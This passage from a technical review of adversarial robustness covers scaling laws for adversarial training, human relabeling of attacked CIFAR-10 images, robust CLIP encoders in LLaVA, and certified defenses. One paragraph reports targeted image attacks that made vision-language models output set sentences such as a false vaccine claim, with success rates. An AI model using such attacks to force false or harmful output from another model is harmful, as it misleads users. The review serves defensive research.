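This gives about 74%, and AutoAttack measured 73.71%. The formula was fitted without the record run, so this result tests it, although the run used only about six times as much compute as the largest fitted one. The formula also predicted the losses on two image datasets left out of the fit. It worked poorly on the worst dataset, for which the team needed a more complicated version.

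### How to spend a compute budget

Training one of these networks takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for language models. The figure is higher because a ten-step TRADES update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

With a fixed number of operations, a larger network must train on fewer pictures. Minimizing the loss under this constraint gives a network size proportional to compute^0.48 and a dataset size proportional to compute^0.52. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about three times as large, trained on about 3.3 times as many pictures. For the collection with the poorest pictures, a simpler fit instead gives a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many pictures.

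By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the number of pictures it trained on, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training compute. The loss also changes little near the best split, so halving the network's size and adding enough pictures to make up for it raises the training compute by only about 10%, and the smaller network takes less compute to run.

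### The predicted plateau

The next table shows the formula's results using the published constants and the best split between network size and data. The record network took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations.

| Training compute | Accuracy with the best generator (FID 1.65) | Accuracy with perfect synthetic pictures (FID 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 × 10^21 | 74% | 78% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 86% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
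| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report assumes perfect training images. With the images they had, the formula levels off at about 84%. In the short term, ten times the compute of the record network would add two to three percentage points.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, who scored about 90% in their test, would take roughly 10^30 operations. That is about 700 million times the compute of the record network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors that were among the fastest in 2024.

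The fitted runs used from about 2 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about a thousand. Extending the formula to 10^30 operations assumes that it holds over a further factor of four billion, up to a network with about 3 trillion weights trained on about 45 trillion pictures.

Whether a fit predicts a plateau depends on the form of the formula. E is a constant that more compute can't reduce, so any fit in which E is positive predicts a plateau, and the data only determine its height. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law without this constant. For one of the better collections, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, while the formula with a plateau predicts 0.61. Their conversion turns these losses into accuracies of 88% and 80%. They treat the two results as similar, but under the power law, 10,000 times more compute would give an accuracy that the other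 formula never reaches with these pictures. Their more complicated version also has a plateau, at a loss that corresponds to about 87% accuracy for perfect pictures.

The conversion from loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty. The plateau is at a loss of 0.48, below the lowest losses in the study, which were around 0.7. If accuracy kept rising linearly as loss fell, it would pass 100% at a loss of 0.34, so the relationship must stop being linear at some point.

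For these reasons, 10^30 is only a rough illustration. Near the plateau, a small change in the target accuracy greatly changes the compute required. With the published constants, 88% accuracy takes about 10^28 operations and 89% takes more than 10^31, while the human average of 90.46% is slightly above the plateau, so no amount of compute reaches it.

All of the fitted networks were WideResNets trained with ten-step TRADES. A better method or architecture would have its own curve, and past changes of this kind brought large gains. A scaling law fitted in 2017 to plain PGD training on the 50,000 original images could not have predicted the gains from synthetic data. More recent gains have been smaller. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues beat the record WideResNet by 1.3 points after training on a similar number of images. The study is therefore good evidence that the current method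 improves slowly with compute, but weak evidence about the limit of robustness in general.

### When people also get it wrong

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that part of the test has no correct answer. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labeled the attacked images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labeled the originals. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labeled the attacked versions.

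The three people were right on 64% of the attacked images on average. Assuming they would also be right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 was right on 44%, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked picture invalid if its original class is no longer recognizable. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelers were right, or if one was right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labelers agreed on the same wrong class. One horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid pictures no longer showed any clear object. The standard test may count the most reasonable answer to any of these pictures as an error.

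Only part of the human error rate of about 10% comes from the attack. Accuracy on the attacked pictures was 25% lower than on the originals, so people must also have misread more than a tenth of the originals. The attack therefore accounts for roughly six of the ten points. Some of the 2,629 pictures may not have been attacked, because the network already misclassified 632 unmodified test images, and AutoAttack normally skips such images.

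The human result comes from only three people in one laboratory, who knew that the pictures had fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and put some of the pictures in an online quiz so that others could add to it. They see the close match between the human result and the predicted plateau as support for both. The match is weaker than it looks, because the predicted plateau ranges from 84% to 90% depending on the formula and the pictures, and the human figure includes ordinary mistakes.

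The main finding, that some attacked pictures really change their meaning, is well supported. The study also provides the count missing from Fort's argument about the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense. That defense would reach its claimed accuracy only if people agreed with the model on about 65% of the successful attacks. Here, even with a much more robust network, only 28% of the failures were invalid pictures, and people agreed with the network's answer on fewer than that.

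Networks and people can share some mistakes without recognizing objects in the same way. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and concluded that robustness does not guarantee that a classifier categorizes images as people do.

### What a repaired attack would require

A repaired attack would keep the budget and add a condition about what people see:

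maximize loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε that people still label y

The new condition has no formula. Asking people to check every step of an attack is impractical, and a second network used as a judge would have adversarial examples of its own. Lowering ε would remove most invalid pictures but also many valid attacks.

As a temporary solution, Bartoldson and colleagues remove the 727 images from the test set, which raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This correction probably overstates the network's robustness. AutoAttack returns one altered picture per image, and if that picture is invalid, a different change within the budget might still fool the network while leaving the object recognizable. An evaluator would have to look for such a change before removing the image.

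Invalid pictures can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show that the ten-step attack used in training can make the same horse look like something between a horse and a dog. The network is then trained to label the altered picture a horse. They don't measure how often this happens or how much it harms the network.

### ImageNet and a billion web pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, made an early attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet, but reported robustness only to single-step attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, reached 50.2% robust accuracy with a small network and 56.3% with a large one at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They used two attack steps per update and started from a network that had already been trained normally. Starting this way raised robust accuracy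 from 37.1% to 41.6% in an experiment with one small network, and heavy random augmentation of the training images raised it further to 46.5%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the record by 11.4 points, to 71.0%, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Their method, AdvXL, trains a large vision transformer first on DataComp-1B, about a billion captioned web images, and then on ImageNet. The network processed 5.12 billion samples in the first stage, ten times as many as the CIFAR-10 record holder did.

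AdvXL saves compute by using smaller images and a shorter attack. Most of the training uses images 84 pixels across, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel images. Only the last 45 million samples are larger. The training attack has two or three steps. Plain adversarial training with two steps takes 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training, and with ten steps it takes 7.7 times as much, based on the count of passes in the previous section.

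*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper, reports a slightly higher figure of 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using synthetic images. The method also had to deal with a fluctuating training loss that led to overfitting.

These scores are close to the CIFAR-10 record, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. But the ImageNet budget is half as large, and the web pictures add variety that CIFAR-10 generators can't supply. On CIFAR-100, where the budget is 8/255 and the top network trained on 50 million synthetic pictures, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

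### Robust encoders for vision-language models

A vision-language model uses words to answer questions about pictures. Many use an image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. CLIP can classify a picture by picking the class name that matches it best, without training on those specific classes. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, passes the encoder's output to a language model.

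Because training CLIP already takes a lot of compute, earlier robust versions started from a finished CLIP encoder and trained it briefly on attacked ImageNet pictures. TeCoA and FARE are the two best-known of these methods. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead used adversarial training from the start. The attack changes each picture so that it matches the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match the changed picture to the right caption. The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, was trained on about 5.8 billion samples from DataComp-1B, with two to four attack steps.

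They compared the encoders at 4/255 with two versions of APGD, on 1,000 random images from each dataset:

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Car models, attacked | Satellite pictures, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 12.7% | 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 88.0% | 5.0% |

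ΔCLIP scores best on nearly every dataset, and its large lead in recognizing car models supports the explanation that brief training on ImageNet overfits to ImageNet. But ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other robust encoders and uses larger images, so the training method doesn't account for the whole difference. It did worse on satellite images, and on CIFAR-10 it kept only 68.0% at half the attack budget of the usual test.

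Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512. If 512 is the number of cores, with two per chip, the training used about 43,000 chip-hours, eight times the estimate for the CIFAR-10 transformer.

The team then put ΔCLIP into LLaVA and trained the combined model on attacked pictures, this time with an attack that makes it predict the wrong next word. This second stage took a day and a half on 32 graphics processors. On questions about photographs, an ordinary LLaVA scored 71.5% with unmodified pictures and 0.3% with pictures attacked at 4/255. LLaVA with FARE's encoder scored 66.4% and 30.5%, and the version trained in both stages scored 69.5% and 61.0%. Training collapsed when the second stage used an ordinary CLIP encoder, so adversarially training the encoder first seems necessary.

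They also tried to make the models produce six specific sentences, such as a false claim about vaccines, using 5,000 attack steps on ten pictures for each sentence. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 100% of tries against ordinary LLaVA, 65% against LLaVA with FARE's encoder, and 3.3% (two of 60) against the version with both stages. Because these attacks are targeted, the untargeted scores are a better measure of general reliability.

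Work in 2026 has continued along both lines. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes already trained CLIP encoders and puts them into LLaVA. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet with AdvXL's, which were first trained on web pictures and captions, and finds that AdvXL's do better. It attributes this to the captions, which link pictures to language before the encoder is connected to a language model.

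None of this has solved the problem for commercial systems. In 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues successfully attacked models from four leading companies, and they describe the robustness of visual recognition as "largely unsolved".

### Training for one budget and testing on another

The models in this section were trained on ℓ∞ changes, and their robustness carries over only partly to other kinds of change. Singh and colleagues tested this with the ℓ2 distance and the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all changes. On a color scale from 0 to 1, their ℓ2 budget of 2 lets an attacker change four color values across the full range, and their ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attacker change 75. The ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, each by at most 4/255.

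The table shows networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes. The last row is AdvXL, whose published scores appear to use the same budgets.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, basic training | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| The same with different first layers | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| The same with better and longer training | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
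| AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The first network lost more than three quarters of its robust accuracy when the attacker switched from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Part of that drop may be because the ℓ1 budget is harder to withstand. The second row is better evidence that ℓ∞ robustness is a poor guide to robustness under other norms. Singh and colleagues replaced the layer that cuts the picture into separate patches with two layers that process overlapping areas. This changed ℓ∞ accuracy by half a point but more than doubled ℓ1 accuracy.

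Larger networks and more data have improved robustness under all three distances. AdvXL is as robust to ℓ2 changes as to ℓ∞ changes, but it still loses 24 points under ℓ1. Training on several distances at once is an obvious remedy, but Singh and colleagues note that a network trained this way does worse on each distance than one trained on that distance alone.

Robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. In the experiments with ΔCLIP and LLaVA, when the attacker had a budget of 8/255, a model whose second training stage used 4/255 scored 43.9% on questions about photographs, while one whose second stage used 8/255 scored 52.4%. On unmodified pictures, the model trained at 8/255 scored lower, at 69.5% compared with 73.8%.

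Robustness to small pixel changes carries over even less to natural variation, which no distance limit describes well. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on natural but difficult images in classification, segmentation and question answering. A robust version of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Certified training

All the scores so far are upper bounds. Certified training produces networks whose robustness a program can prove for individual images. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With a budget of 8/255, a color value of 100 becomes the range from 92 to 108. Each layer turns the ranges it receives into ranges that contain every possible output. If the correct class's logit range lies entirely above every other class's range, no change within the budget can alter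 the answer.

The ranges are usually wider than necessary. Suppose a and b are two input changes between −1 and 1, a layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b, and the margin of the correct class is 3 − u − v. Since u + v = 2a, the margin is never below 1, so the answer is always correct. But the method treats u and v as if they varied independently from −2 to 2, so it calculates a lowest margin of −1 and can't prove that the answer is correct. The excess width tends to grow with every layer, which makes deep networks hard to certify.

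Certified training therefore computes the loss from the worst logits in the calculated ranges. The network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow, but this restricts what else it can learn. The only CIFAR-10 network with a proof on RobustBench has five layers and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half the top-ranked network's clean accuracy.

The obstacle for interval methods is accuracy rather than compute. Calculating the two ends of every range takes about as much work as two forward passes, so both training and the proof take less compute than a ten-step attack. Tighter methods of calculating the ranges can take far more.

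### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can use a network of any size, because it uses only the network's predictions. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common prediction. An attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the shifted copies cover nearly the same region as the original ones, so the share of votes for the winning class can't fall far.

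Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that get the winning class. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 distance below the following radius can alter the answer:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 99%, it is 2.33, so the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.58. For p = 80% and the same σ, the radius is 0.21.

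Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample and uses a value that the true share almost certainly exceeds. The guarantee then has a small chance of being wrong, such as one in a thousand. If all 100,000 copies in a sample agree, that value is about 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ. A larger radius needs more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

RobustBench cites a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a defense with a concrete guarantee. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. AdvXL kept 70.4% accuracy under attack at what appears to be four times that budget, but a stronger attack could lower its score, but not the certified one. The certified result dates from 2019 and the RobustBench entry from 2020, so proofs can achieve at least 49% today.

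Smoothing works poorly for ℓ∞ budgets. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.7. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be about 0.46, or 116 color levels, to certify that distance. For an ImageNet picture at 4/255, the distance is 6.1 and σ would have to be 1.6, which is more than the full range of pixel values.

Most of the compute goes into using the network rather than training it. Training adds noise to the images but takes about as much compute as ordinary training. A proof that uses 100,000 noisy copies of an image takes 100,000 forward passes, roughly ten times as much compute as running the full AutoAttack suite on an image that survives all four attacks. A company could use fewer copies for everyday predictions, but each prediction would still take many times as much compute as one from an ordinary network.

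Proofs don't solve the problem of invalid pictures either. A proof for a picture of a horse covers every change within the budget of 8/255. If one of those changes makes the horse look like a dog, the proof guarantees that the network will still classify it as a horse.
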